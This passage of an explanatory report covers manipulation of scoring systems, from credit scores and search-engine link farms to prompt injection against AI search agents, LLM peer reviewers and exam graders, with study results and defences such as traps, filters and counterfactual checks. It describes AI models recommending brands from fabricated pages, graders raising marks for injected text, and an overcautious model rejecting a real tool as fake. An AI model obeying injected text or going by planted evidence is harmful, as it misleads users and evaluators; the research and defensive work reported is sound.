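People therefore change a feature more when it carries more weight, and less when it is costly to change. With several features, the lender chooses a constant a and weights w₁, w₂ and so on to minimise the average of

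(y − a − Σ wₖ(xₖ + wₖ/cₖ))²

Here y is what the lender wants to know, xₖ is the person's natural level of feature k, and cₖ is that person's cost of changing it. An ordinary rule leaves out wₖ/cₖ, on the assumption that nobody will change their features in response.

Some people find it easier than others to manipulate a feature, so the lender can't tell whether a high score comes from being a good borrower or from being good at manipulation. If everyone changed the feature by the same amount, the lender could just subtract that amount.

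#### An example with two features

Suppose a lender wants to estimate how reliable applicants are, and can see their bank balance and their record of paying bills. Each feature equals true reliability plus a random error. True reliability has a variance of 6, and the errors have a variance of 1 for the balance and 2 for the bills. If everyone behaves naturally, the balance is the better guide, and the best weights are 0.6 for the balance and 0.3 for the bills.

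But half of the applicants can borrow money from friends to raise their balance, with c = 1/16. The other half can't, and the bill record is too hard for anyone to fake. With a weight of 0.6, each manipulator raises the balance by 0.6 × 16 = 9.6 units and gains 5.76 points. If the lender subtracts the average gain of 2.88 points from everyone's score, manipulators still score 2.88 points too high, and honest applicants score 2.88 points too low.

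| Rule | Weight on balance | Weight on bills | Average squared error if nobody manipulates | Average squared error after people respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 8.9 |
| Balance left out | 0 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Adjusted for manipulation | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The adjusted rule moves most of the weight to the bill record. Cutting the weight on the balance to a third of its original value reduces the manipulators' gain to a ninth, from 5.76 points to 0.64, because they manipulate less and each extra unit counts for less. The lender's scores would be less accurate if nobody manipulated, but the lender does better than if it ignored the balance, which still contains useful information.

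Manipulation is sometimes informative. If the people who can change a feature most easily are also the ones the lender wants, the method can give that feature more weight.

#### Yes-or-no decisions

A cut-off changes who has a reason to manipulate. Suppose the cut-off is 60, a loan is worth 50 to an applicant, and raising the score by d points costs d²/2. Manipulation is then worthwhile for anyone less than 10 points short, so applicants with honest scores above 50 can get loans. The European bank's officers similarly concentrated on applications near the cut-off.

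The lender could raise the cut-off to 70, so that only applicants with honest scores above 60 would find it worthwhile to get past it. But applicants with honest scores between 60 and 70, whom the lender wanted to approve, would then have to manipulate their scores to get a loan.

Hardt and his co-authors showed that finding a nearly optimal rule can be computationally intractable, but they gave an efficient method for certain kinds of costs. Björkegren and colleagues use weighted sums and squared costs, which belong to this easier class.

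#### Why retraining may not work

Companies more often keep their rules secret and retrain them on new data, much as Colombia issued new versions of its poverty score. The weakness is that retraining fits each new rule to how people responded to the previous one.

Björkegren and colleagues simulated a case with three features in which manipulation could do a lot of damage. The ordinary rule had an average squared error of 0.25 on the data used to build it, but about 4,198 once people responded. After retraining, the error appeared to be only 1.9 but rose to 1,491 in use. The next round produced nearly the original rule, and later rounds kept alternating between high and low weight on the feature that was easiest to change. The adjusted rule had an error of about 7 both before and after people responded.

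Retraining sometimes does better than this. In simulations based on data from the Kenya field experiment, its performance came close to that of the adjusted rule after about four rounds, but then began to deteriorate.

### A field experiment in Nairobi

Lenders in Kenya use phone data to decide who gets small digital loans, so their customers have reason to work out what the lenders reward. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 Bloomberg report about a fraudster who spent several months testing a lender's formula with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in one day and vanished.

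The researchers worked with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, to build an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of how people used their phones, such as the number of calls they made and how often they charged the battery. They recruited 1,557 adults with smartphones. Financial rules prevented the researchers from making real loans, so the app paid participants according to how they used their phones.

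#### Measuring the cost of changing behaviour

In some weeks, participants received a payment that didn't depend on their phone use, so the researchers could record how they normally used their phones. In other weeks, the app randomly assigned each participant an incentive to change one aspect of their phone use. One participant might earn 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call, while another might lose money for each call.

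In the model, a participant offered w cents per action changes their behaviour by w/c, where c reflects the cost of changing it. The researchers could therefore estimate c from how much behaviour changed. The last column below applies these estimates to someone without advanced technical skills who is offered one cent per action.

| Behaviour | Estimated c | Extra actions per week |
|---|---|---|
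| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
| Receiving a text | 0.037 | 27 |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Receiving texts from one more person | 6.04 | 0.2 |

Some of these estimates are imprecise. In a simpler analysis, raising the payment by one cent per text led to about 25 extra texts, but with a standard error of 16. The general ordering is still plausible, because a text is cheaper than a call and making a call is easier than getting someone else to make one. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it about twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th.

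#### Paying people to look rich

In the final stage, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if it predicted that they had a particular trait, such as a high income. Other challenges rewarded people for appearing to have traits such as being intelligent or married. The researchers randomly assigned each participant either an ordinary rule or one adjusted for manipulation. They also varied whether participants saw the rule's formula. Those who did could use a calculator in the app to see how changing their behaviour would affect their payment.

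The two rules for income were:

| Behaviour | Ordinary rule, cents per action | Adjusted rule, cents per action |
|---|---|---|
| Making a call | +0.63 | +0.54 |
| Sending a text | −0.40 | −0.11 |
| Receiving a text | +0.07 | 0 |
| Sending or receiving a text in the evening | 0 | −0.12 |

The adjusted rule put much less weight on outgoing texts and none on incoming texts. It kept most of the weight on calls, which were about 14 times as costly to change as texts.

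The researchers compared each payment with what the participant should have received given their actual trait. The next table shows the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) across all traits.

| Situation | Ordinary rule | Adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Natural behaviour | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| People had an incentive but didn't see the formula | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| People had an incentive and saw the formula | $4.64 | $4.13 |

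When participants saw the formula, the adjusted rule's error was 11% smaller (p = 0.021). For income alone, the adjusted rule also did slightly better, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.495).

Disclosing the ordinary formula increased its error by 23%. If a lender had switched to the adjusted formula and disclosed it, the error would have been 9.3% higher than with the ordinary formula kept secret. Disclosing the adjusted formula increased its own error by about 11%.

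This suggests that a lender can explain its decisions without losing as much accuracy as it might fear. Transparency still had a drawback, since secrecy did hinder manipulation over a single week. About 61% of the measured changes in behaviour went in the wrong direction for earning more money when participants didn't know the formula, while about 75% went in the right direction when they did. But the participants had much less time to experiment than Bloomberg's fraudster, and someone who can request repeated scores, as the bank's loan officers could, may not need to see a formula.

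#### How strong is the evidence?

The experiment tested the rules on people who were trying to earn money, which makes it more convincing than a simulation. Some participants had earlier received payments for the same behaviours that the final rules used, so the researchers repeated the comparison without those participants. With the formulas disclosed, the errors were almost the same, at $4.68 and $4.11.

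When selecting traits for the experiment, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) favoured those for which the ordinary and adjusted rules differed substantially, as they explain in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*. The average benefit may therefore be smaller elsewhere. Phone use was also a weak predictor of traits such as income and intelligence, explaining about 3% of the variation in each. The study didn't test whether the method would reduce defaults on real loans.

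The model was better at finding a good rule than at predicting how badly an ordinary one would do. It predicted an error of $7.78 for the ordinary rules after disclosure, but the actual error was $4.64. For the adjusted rules, it predicted $4.02, close to the actual $4.13. Björkegren and colleagues infer that cost estimates may not need to be exact, as long as they help the lender avoid rules that are especially easy to manipulate.

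Measuring how hard each behaviour is to manipulate by experiment is expensive, so the researchers also asked 171 people, including 13 experts, how much Kenyans would change various behaviours for money. The survey estimates correlated only weakly with the experimental ones (0.30). In simulations, the survey estimates still substantially improved the rule for income but made little difference to the rule for intelligence.

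### Where the method stops working

The method protects a rule against kinds of manipulation whose costs the lender can estimate. The Kenyan experiment produced cost estimates for 64 of the more than 1,000 features the app recorded. The estimates cover real changes in how people used their phones. Someone who found a way to feed the app false records might be able to add a thousand calls as easily as one, and weights based on these estimates would then offer little protection.

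Manipulation can also become easier when someone starts selling a shortcut. A long credit history takes years to build, but a borrower can acquire one much more easily by paying a company to arrange access to a stranger's card. In a case like this, a lender could use the market price to estimate how easy manipulation has become. At the European bank, the bank's own officers changed the figures, so the bank would instead need to know how easily they could leave out a debt.

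Even with perfect cost estimates, the method can't detect whether the decision-maker has chosen an unfair goal, criteria or list of eligible people. In the roofing example, the official could favour firm A by giving points for having roofed schools in the county. Other firms would find that experience very hard to fake, so the method would not reduce its weight.

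## Web pages written for search engines and AI answers

Like the lender in the worked example, search engines began in the late 1990s to give more weight to evidence that was harder to fake. They have kept changing their criteria since, because a high place in the results is worth money and anyone can publish a web page.

A search engine scores pages for each query and lists the highest-scoring ones first. The company that runs it keeps the exact criteria secret, but a site's owner can change a page, check its new rank and try again, much as the European bank's loan officers did with rejected applications. Google forbids using automated queries to check ranks, but it can't stop people from searching by hand.

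### From keywords to links

Early search engines relied heavily on the words in a page, which left them open to manipulation because the page's author controlled all of the inputs. A page that often mentioned cheap flights probably was about cheap flights, until site owners began repeating the phrase to rank higher. Google calls this keyword stuffing, and its spam policies still forbid it, along with tricks such as white text on a white background.

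In 1998, Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, described a score called PageRank that used links from other pages. It treats a link as a recommendation, and gives more weight to links from pages that themselves rank highly. A page's PageRank is the share of time that an imaginary surfer would spend on it. At each step, the surfer has an 85% chance of following a random link on the current page, and a 15% chance of jumping to a random page anywhere. On a web of N pages, the score of page p is

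PR(p) = 0.15/N + 0.85 × Σ PR(q)/L(q)

where the sum covers every page q that links to p, and L(q) is the number of links on q.

Suppose the whole web consists of a town council's page and the pages of two roofing firms, A and B. Both firms link to the council, but the council links only to A. No page links to B, so it scores 0.15/3 = 0.05. The council scores 0.486, so A scores 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.486 = 0.464.

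B then builds a link farm, a group of pages that exist only to raise another page's rank. It creates two pages that link to its own and replaces its link to the council with links to the new pages.

| Page | Before the link farm | After the link farm |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 0.486 | 0.200 |
| Firm A | 0.464 | 0.200 |
| Firm B | 0.050 | 0.292 |
| Each farm page | – | 0.154 |

B now ranks first, although no independent page links to it. A surfer who lands on any of B's three pages keeps moving among them until the next random jump. Two pages are enough only because this web is so small. On the real web, a new page starts with a tiny share of the total, so a farm needs a great many pages or some links from sites that already rank well.

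People therefore began buying links. Google's definition of link spam includes paying for links, sending someone a free product in exchange for a link, and using software to create links. Firms may still buy links as advertising if the code marks them as sponsored or as links Google should not follow.

### Mass-produced text and borrowed reputation

A site can also try to rank by publishing a slightly different page for every query people might type. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) introduced a policy against "scaled content abuse", which covers such pages whether people or software wrote them. A site violates the policy if it generates many pages mainly to manipulate rankings and not to help users, and Google has to infer that purpose from the pages. Using AI to write a page is not a violation in itself.

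The same announcement introduced policies on two ways of borrowing a good reputation. Someone can buy an expired web address, as when casino pages appear on the former site of an elementary school. Or a respected site can host pages for an outsider, as when a medical site carries a list of the "best casinos". This works because Google generally assumes that a new page is as good as the rest of its site. Borrowers who paid to join strangers' credit-card accounts were likewise using a real reputation that someone else had earned.

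Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) also covers what happens when publishers move penalised pages. It explains that moving the content to another established site solves the problem for the old host but may create the same problem for the new one, while moving it to a new address with no reputation is much less likely to break the policy. This is an unusually direct attempt to stop manipulation from moving elsewhere, because the page can stay online but has to rank without an established site's reputation.

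The rule is harder to apply than one against white text. Google's reviewers consider who wrote a page, whether its design and quality match the rest of the site, and whether copies appear elsewhere, but no single factor is decisive. Google would probably act against an unsigned article promoting cannabis oil that a business publication had copied from a marketplace. It would probably allow a coupon section that a publisher edits itself and openly runs with a partner.

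### When a machine chooses the sources

Someone looking at ten search results can compare them and skip the ones that look like advertising. An AI search system instead retrieves pages, selects some and writes one answer, usually with citations. Because the system does the comparing, a page's text can influence the answer's conclusion as well as the page's rank. But the page first has to get into the search results, unlike an essay submitted directly to an AI grader.

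In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) put 120 questions to 10 AI search platforms and collected 17,211 citations. Each platform's 20 most-cited sites received 20.5% to 70.8% of its citations. Many of those sites publish posts from the public. The researchers tried to open accounts and post on 22 publishing platforms linked to frequently cited sites, and 15 had low or medium barriers to both.

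This is another way to borrow a reputation, and Google's site reputation policy doesn't cover it because the policy exempts forums and other sites designed for user posts. The exemption makes sense for a list of links, where readers can see that they are opening a forum thread. But an AI answer may repeat the claim without making clear that it came from an anonymous comment.

Some platforms also favoured their owners' sites. Baidu's Wenxin gave 24.4% of its citations to sites that Baidu owned or had close ties to, 13.7 times the share those sites received on the other platforms. Baidu may just find its own sites easier to search, but a company that runs an evaluator can also have a stake in the result.

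### From getting cited to getting recommended

*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a review of 45 studies, credits Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues with naming generative engine optimisation (GEO), the practice of writing for AI systems that generate answers, and with creating its first experimental protocol. According to *Humanity's Last Choice* (2026), their 2024 paper tested changes such as more authoritative phrasing, added citations and more fluent prose, and found that such features can affect whether a source appears in the answer.

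*What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) explains that that study measured visibility partly by counting the words in sentences that cite a source, with an adjustment for where they appear. If sentences citing a shop's page make up 60 words of a 200-word answer, the page's share is 30% before that adjustment. The share would be the same if those sentences warned readers not to buy anything from the shop.

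*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether language models would recommend a brand promoted by fabricated search results. Thirteen models answered 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. The researchers intercepted the models' searches and replaced one to three of the top results with fabricated ones promoting the brand, without putting any fabricated page on the live web. They did this in six ways for each question, and a separate AI judge decided whether the answer recommended the brand.

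The overall rate ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, with GPT-5.4-mini at 0.8%. It also depended heavily on the kind of fabrication.

| Fabricated evidence | Average of 13 models | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions to the AI | 0.3% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Hidden false facts | 2.4% | 0.0% | 18.2% |
| A search summary that doesn't match its page | 1.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
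| One page from an invented institution | 14.2% | 0.0% | 27.3% |
| Three pages that seem to agree independently | 24.8% | 2.3% | 72.7% |
| An invented authority, with a review and a forum post citing it | 37.2% | 2.3% | 65.9% |

Hidden commands almost never worked on the models, but false evidence often did. In a further test on Gemini 3 Flash, fabricated pages that were apparently independent succeeded in 39% of cases with one page, 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating a single source made little difference. Neither did moving the fabricated pages up or down the list of ten, although site owners have traditionally competed for high positions. Someone trying to influence this model would gain more from several modestly ranked pages on different sites than from one page in first place.

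Cheaper models tended to do worse than more expensive ones in the same family. Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended the promoted brand in 12.5% of cases, and DeepSeek's V4 Flash did so in 20.1%, compared with 9.1% for V4 Pro. Counting only outright recommendations also misses some influence. When the fabricated authority and its two supporters did not secure a recommendation, the answer still moved substantially towards their claim in 15% of cases.

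These rates assume that the manipulator's pages already appear in the search results. They also depend on an AI judge, GPT-5.4-mini, which was one of the models tested, though a second judge from another company agreed with it on a sample of cases.

### How hard is it to get in?

Liu and colleagues tested this on the live web in April 2026. They published harmless articles containing invented phrases and numbers so they could recognise their own material in an answer. For an invented concept that nobody else had written about, 8 of the 10 platforms cited the articles within seven days.

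| Topic | Platforms that cited the articles | Answers citing them after the first citation | Answers repeating an invented detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Existing debate about technology | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The last two columns leave out answers given before a platform first cited the articles. Across all topics and the whole week, 17.5% of answers cited them and 7.5% repeated an invented detail. Existing coverage seems to offer some protection, though the topics also differed in other ways.

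The site an article appeared on mattered more than the number of articles. In all five matched comparisons, articles on frequently cited sites appeared in answers before articles on rarely cited ones. In one comparison, 40 posts on a self-hosted blog received no citations within a week. Some platforms kept citing the team's articles for days after the team deleted them.

The researchers also paid a GEO company $14 to promote an invented research topic. The company published 13 posts in 28 minutes, and within an hour the AI platform Doubao was citing one of them and repeating its invented details. This shows that someone can buy this kind of influence very cheaply, though a single purchase can't establish how often such services work.

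Manipulators don't necessarily need new pages. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied AI systems that run many searches and write a long report. Running many searches may not protect such a system from one bad source, because related questions often led to the same few public pages. One system retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products.

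Zhang and colleagues simulated adding about 13 words to the search summary of one such page. In one case, the words promoted a nonexistent restaurant in Austin, and the report called it "highly recommended". Three open-source systems mentioned the promoted name in 38% to 51% of the runs in which they received the altered text, or 22% to 37% of all runs. When the researchers instead added a longer passage to full Reddit threads, the systems mentioned the name in 18% to 31% of runs, even though the passage made up less than 4% of what they retrieved. The team couldn't test the commercial systems this way without putting false text on the real web.

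### Incidents and company responses

In February 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain described in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* how he published a false article on a personal website that named him as a champion hot-dog eater. ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were repeating the claim by the next day. The test was easy because presumably nobody else had written about Germain's hot-dog eating, as with the invented concept in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

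Google changed its policy page on 15 May to state that its spam rules also cover AI answers in its search engine, PPC Land reported. Google described this as a clarification of rules it already enforced, according to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*. ForkLog reported that sites that insert hidden instructions for Google's AI could lose rank or disappear from the results. Hidden instructions are easy to define and prohibit, but they were the least effective method in Chen and colleagues' test.

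False evidence is harder to write a rule against. A shop that claims to sell "the best and cheapest smartphones" may win a model's recommendation because its text matches the user's question. As *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024) points out, matching likely queries is normal practice in search optimisation, so a company that wanted to forbid false claims like this would have to check whether each one was true.

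After an early draft of Zhang and colleagues' study appeared, moderators of Reddit forums about medical supplements reported real attempts to plant material for AI systems and changed their rules. The researchers then simulated an attack on 460 questions about supplements, and the AI's report recommended a nonexistent compound in 10% of cases. Six of the 10 companies that Liu and colleagues notified acknowledged the notification and indicated they would consider it in future product work.

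Misleading shops still reach users through AI answers. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports a test by the company Podqi in which risky shopping sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. More than half of those answers recommended the site as a place to shop, and only 9% warned against it. Some of these sites may have been built to deceive shoppers directly rather than to influence AI answers.

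Gemini did best in this test, although a Gemini model did worst in Chen and colleagues' study. The tests used different questions and probably different models. Part of the reason may also be that Google's spam filters remove many bad pages before Gemini reads them. Chen and colleagues bypassed the filters by inserting the pages themselves.

### Did manipulation fall, and who paid for the defences?

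Google's policies show how manipulation changed form but give no figures for how much there was at each stage. The old methods are still on the list of forbidden practices, so they haven't disappeared. They have probably become less profitable, since a manipulator who could still win by repeating keywords would have little reason to pay for links or for space on a medical site. But even if each false page gains less, there could be far more of them now that AI can write them.

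In tests of AI systems, false evidence worked much better than hidden commands. But the researchers chose which methods to try, so the tests also can't show how real manipulators respond when a company blocks one method.

Defences against manipulation can also harm honest sites. In November 2024, Google (2024) said that its systems now assess sections of a site independently, so a section that used to benefit from the whole site's reputation might lose traffic. A newspaper's good recipe pages could lose traffic this way, as could its rented casino pages. Site owners can appeal against a manual penalty, but if an automatic system ranks a section lower, they may not know there is anything to appeal against.

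Zhang and colleagues blocked eight sites with public posts, which stopped the attack on those sites and lowered an automated quality score only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers warn that the score may not capture the value of first-hand experience, which is often why people read forums. A more selective filter that looked for unnatural language would have removed the wrong text, because the planted passages were more fluent than ordinary comments.

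Telling a model to be suspicious has mixed results. In Chen and colleagues' study, a prompt to scrutinise and cross-check sources reduced Gemini 3 Flash's rate from 31.4% to 24.6% and MiniMax-M2.7's from 17.4% to 6.1%. But too much suspicion also does harm. The researchers asked two of the most resistant models about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real AI agent program. Without any manipulation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons as fake or unsafe in 8 of 10 cases, while GPT-5.4-mini did not reject any. When the results contained three fabricated pages, however, GPT-5.4-mini recommended a nonexistent add-on in all 10 cases and supplied the command to install it.

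One of these trade-offs could be measured because Google's current policy differs by region. Outside the European Economic Area, a page that borrows a site's reputation can receive a manual penalty. Inside it, the penalty has no effect, but Google may separate the page from the rest of the site and rank it on its own merits. Researchers could compare the same pages' ranks in both regions to see how much the penalty adds once a page has lost its borrowed reputation, and how often it affects pages that users would have found helpful.

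## Papers, exam answers and job applications written for an AI reader

A research paper, exam answer or job application goes straight to its evaluator, unlike a web page. When the evaluator is a large language model (LLM), the person being evaluated writes much of the model's input.

This gives the person an influence that nobody has over a formula. In the roofing example, the formula took two numbers from each bid, so a sentence addressed to the scoring system would have done nothing. An LLM judge receives its instructions, the scoring rules and the submission all as text. It usually distinguishes instructions from the material to assess, but sometimes it treats part of the submission as an instruction. Someone who should control only the submission can then override the scoring rules. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

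### Hidden instructions in research papers

Journals and conferences ask researchers to review submitted papers, and some reviewers now pass the job to an LLM. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* reported that 17 papers on arXiv, a site where researchers post work before review, contained hidden instructions telling AI tools to review them favourably. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan and KAIST in South Korea. Most of the papers were in computer science, according to The Japan Times.

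Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 papers with hidden prompts on arXiv and none on four similar sites. Seven of the prompts were identical, which suggests that authors copied the idea from each other. The true number of papers is probably higher, because an author can include a prompt in the version sent to reviewers and remove it before posting the paper publicly.

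One author planned to withdraw a paper. A Waseda professor defended the practice as a response to "lazy reviewers" who used AI despite conference bans, iAfrica reported. Hidden instructions affect only reviewers who use AI to read the paper, but Lin points out that they consistently favoured the author, whereas a real trap would expose the reviewer without helping the author. The International Conference on Machine Learning's *Publication Ethics* page compares the practice to offering a bribe to a reviewer who isn't supposed to take one.

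Some authors may not have thought of adding instructions for an AI reviewer as cheating. Blog of the APA's *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025) describes one who added an instruction without consulting the co-authors and realised there was a problem only when a conference rejected the paper for misconduct.

It's unclear how much these instructions achieved. Lin cites an experiment in which injected text raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. But in Lin's own tests, hidden instructions made no difference when the user explicitly asked for a negative review or critical comments. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 publications and records, reports that some AI reviewers are much more resistant than others. It finds little evidence that such manipulation has changed conferences' decisions.

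### How conferences and publishers responded

ICML found hidden instructions in a handful of the papers it had accepted in 2025, but let the papers stand because the conference was about a week away. Its rules for 2026 are much harsher. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, one hidden instruction can get every paper by the same author rejected, whether or not all the authors knew about it. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues warned the heads of research groups that they could lose all their submissions, which gives them a strong reason to check what junior colleagues put in the files.

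Another major conference, ICLR, treats hidden instructions as misconduct, according to *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026). Guidelines in South Korea also ban them, as Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) noted in September.

In November 2026, Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reported that Taylor & Francis had retracted a biomechanics paper that contained a hidden instruction. The publisher said the paper had breached its editorial policies, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026). Retraction Watch also describes an instruction that Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University in Sweden, found hidden in a preprint figure. Brown said the journal version didn't contain the text, so a search of published papers alone would have missed it.

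#### Traps for reviewers

Conference organisers have also used hidden instructions to catch reviewers who break the rules on AI. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML checked reviewers who had agreed not to use LLMs at all. The organisers hid a request in each paper for an AI to include two phrases, drawn at random from a list of 170,000, in its review. A person then checked every review that contained both phrases. The organisers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001.

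The ICML organisers caught 506 reviewers using LLMs despite the ban, and their 795 flagged reviews were about 1% of the total. Of these reviewers, 398 were reviewing in return for having their own papers considered, and ICML rejected 497 papers as a result. The organisers admit that the trap was easy to avoid and may have caught only the most careless users. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports a later survey in which 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban said they had used an LLM anyway. The 506 were only about 3% of ICML's more than 17,000 reviewers. Many of those 17,000 weren't under the ban, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable, but the trap probably missed a lot of people.

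Traps can also hurt innocent authors. NeurIPS, another large AI conference, set similar traps in 2026. One reviewer, Sören Auer, initially rejected a paper because he thought its authors had inserted the hidden text, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). He changed his mind after finding hidden text in a second paper. The organisers told reviewers who noticed the text not to penalise the papers, but some reviewers may have rejected a paper without asking.

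### Job applications

According to Lin, job applicants hid instructions in their résumés before researchers hid them in papers. Lin doesn't say how many applicants did this or how often it worked. Counting the attempts would require access to the applications, which employers rarely publish. Researchers could count the papers with hidden instructions only because the files were public.

An applicant may also gain an advantage without hiding anything. Studies cited by Liu, Kondo and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems*, found that LLM judges favour their own writing and text whose wording is predictable to them. Those studies weren't about hiring, but if the findings carry over, an applicant who drafts a cover letter with the employer's own model would have an edge over an equally qualified person who writes without help.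 An employer could test its own system by having it score real letters and AI-rewritten versions that state the same facts.

### AI grading of exam answers

Teachers can have an LLM mark students' answers against a rubric, a set of written grading criteria. *Important You should give me full credits!* (Li, Filippov and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily students could raise their marks by adding instructions to their answers. Five models graded 100 real answers to each of 30 questions in artificial intelligence, essay writing, chemistry and earth science. The study assumed that the student didn't know the questions or the rubric in advance, so the same added text had to work on any question.

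The additions raised the mark in 56.9% of attempts on average, although the answers were no better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant grader. Two of the three attack methods worked on it less than 10% of the time, but the third worked more often.

Li and colleagues then tried two defences: a warning in the grader's instructions, and PIGuard, a separate model that screened each answer for injected instructions. The table shows how well each defence worked against the method that was most effective overall. The gains are averages over all attempts, as a percentage of the marking scale.

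| Grader | Marks raised despite the warning | Average gain | Marks raised despite the filter | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 73% | 11.9% | 15% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56% | 20.7% | 23% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 12.0% | 16% | 6.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 84% | 40.0% | 17% | 8.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 29.7% | 18% | 5.1% |

The warning changed the marks of honest answers by less than 1%, but it left most of the graders easy to manipulate. The filter worked much better, though the results slightly overstate its effectiveness because the researchers gave every answer it caught the mark that the answer had received without the added text. A school would have to remove that text or ask a teacher to mark the answer again.

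Filters also work best on attacks that resemble familiar ones. PIGuard caught 94% of the most familiar kind of attack and 78% of the most effective kind. A second filter caught 96% of the most familiar kind but only 3% of the most effective. A school that tested the second filter only on familiar attacks would wrongly conclude that it catches nearly all attacks.

False alarms matter more when few students cheat. The results for the familiar attacks imply that PIGuard flagged about 0.4% of honest answers. If 10 students out of 1,000 cheated in this way, PIGuard would catch about nine and flag about four honest students. Roughly three in ten of the flagged students would be innocent, so someone should read a flagged answer before accusing the student.

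Using several different models as graders may help. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which attackers evaded single defences 32% to 67% of the time, while panels of seven different models cut the success rate to as low as 10% to 19%. It also reports that judges are harder to fool when they compare two answers than when they score each one separately. But seven models cost more to run than one, and a student usually needs a mark rather than a place in a ranking. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences and found that none was best on security, ordinary accuracy and cost at once.

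### Grading an answer against a false reference

Liu, Kondo and their co-authors propose a check based on the principle that a fair grade should depend on the right answer. It doesn't require identifying the trick.

Suppose a question asks which city hosted the 2002 Winter Olympics. The grader first compares the student's answer with the correct reference, Salt Lake City. It then grades the same answer with "penguin" as the reference. An honest answer of "Salt Lake City" should pass the first time and fail the second. If an answer passes both times, matching the reference can't explain both passes, so something else in the text probably does.

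| Against the correct reference | Against the false reference | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Fail | Correct answer |
| Pass | Pass | Manipulation |
| Fail | Either | Wrong answer |

The researchers tested this on 600 questions, each with a correct answer, a wrong one and a manipulated one. With ordinary grading, GPT-4o accepted 95.8% of the manipulated answers, and its overall accuracy was 67%. The second check raised its accuracy to 96%, though the share of correct answers it accepted fell slightly, from 97.8% to 94.7%. The method worked much less well with weaker models such as GPT-3.5-turbo, which often missed the manipulation even with the false reference.

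These models are old, but the principle doesn't depend on a particular one. The main limitation is that someone has to know the right answer, so the method suits a history quiz but not a research paper or a cover letter, which has no single correct text to replace. It also won't catch a wrong answer that the grader mistakes for the right one.

For research papers, one can change the evidence instead of the reference. Wang and colleagues made 931 altered versions of 133 accepted papers. In 391 of them, they broke an important link between the evidence and the claims; the rest had only harmless changes. AI reviewers' scores for the two groups did not differ significantly. If a reviewer's score hardly depends on whether the evidence supports the claims, authors have good reason to work on something other than the evidence.

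### Persuasive style

A hidden instruction can be filtered out because it is a separate piece of text that doesn't belong in a paper. Lin suggests that journals compare the text stored in a file with the text that software recognises in an image of the page. A large difference means the file contains something a human reader can't see.

Checking for hidden text doesn't catch persuasive writing, because all of it is visible and any sentence could appear in an honest paper. Gal (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, reports that rewording only a paper's abstract raised its rating by an average of 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer, and by 0.88 points with GPT-5.4 Mini. Both models also gave the paper higher scores for soundness, although the research hadn't changed. The rewording took about five minutes and cost about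 $1 for a 10-page paper, and it didn't require knowing which model would review it.

Wang and colleagues describe two studies that rewrote more than the abstract. One repeatedly revised the presentation using feedback from an AI reviewer, without changing the evidence, and raised scores by an average of 1.21 points out of 10. The reviewer's criticism of a weakness sometimes became milder or disappeared even though the weakness remained. The other study found an average gain of 0.45 points.

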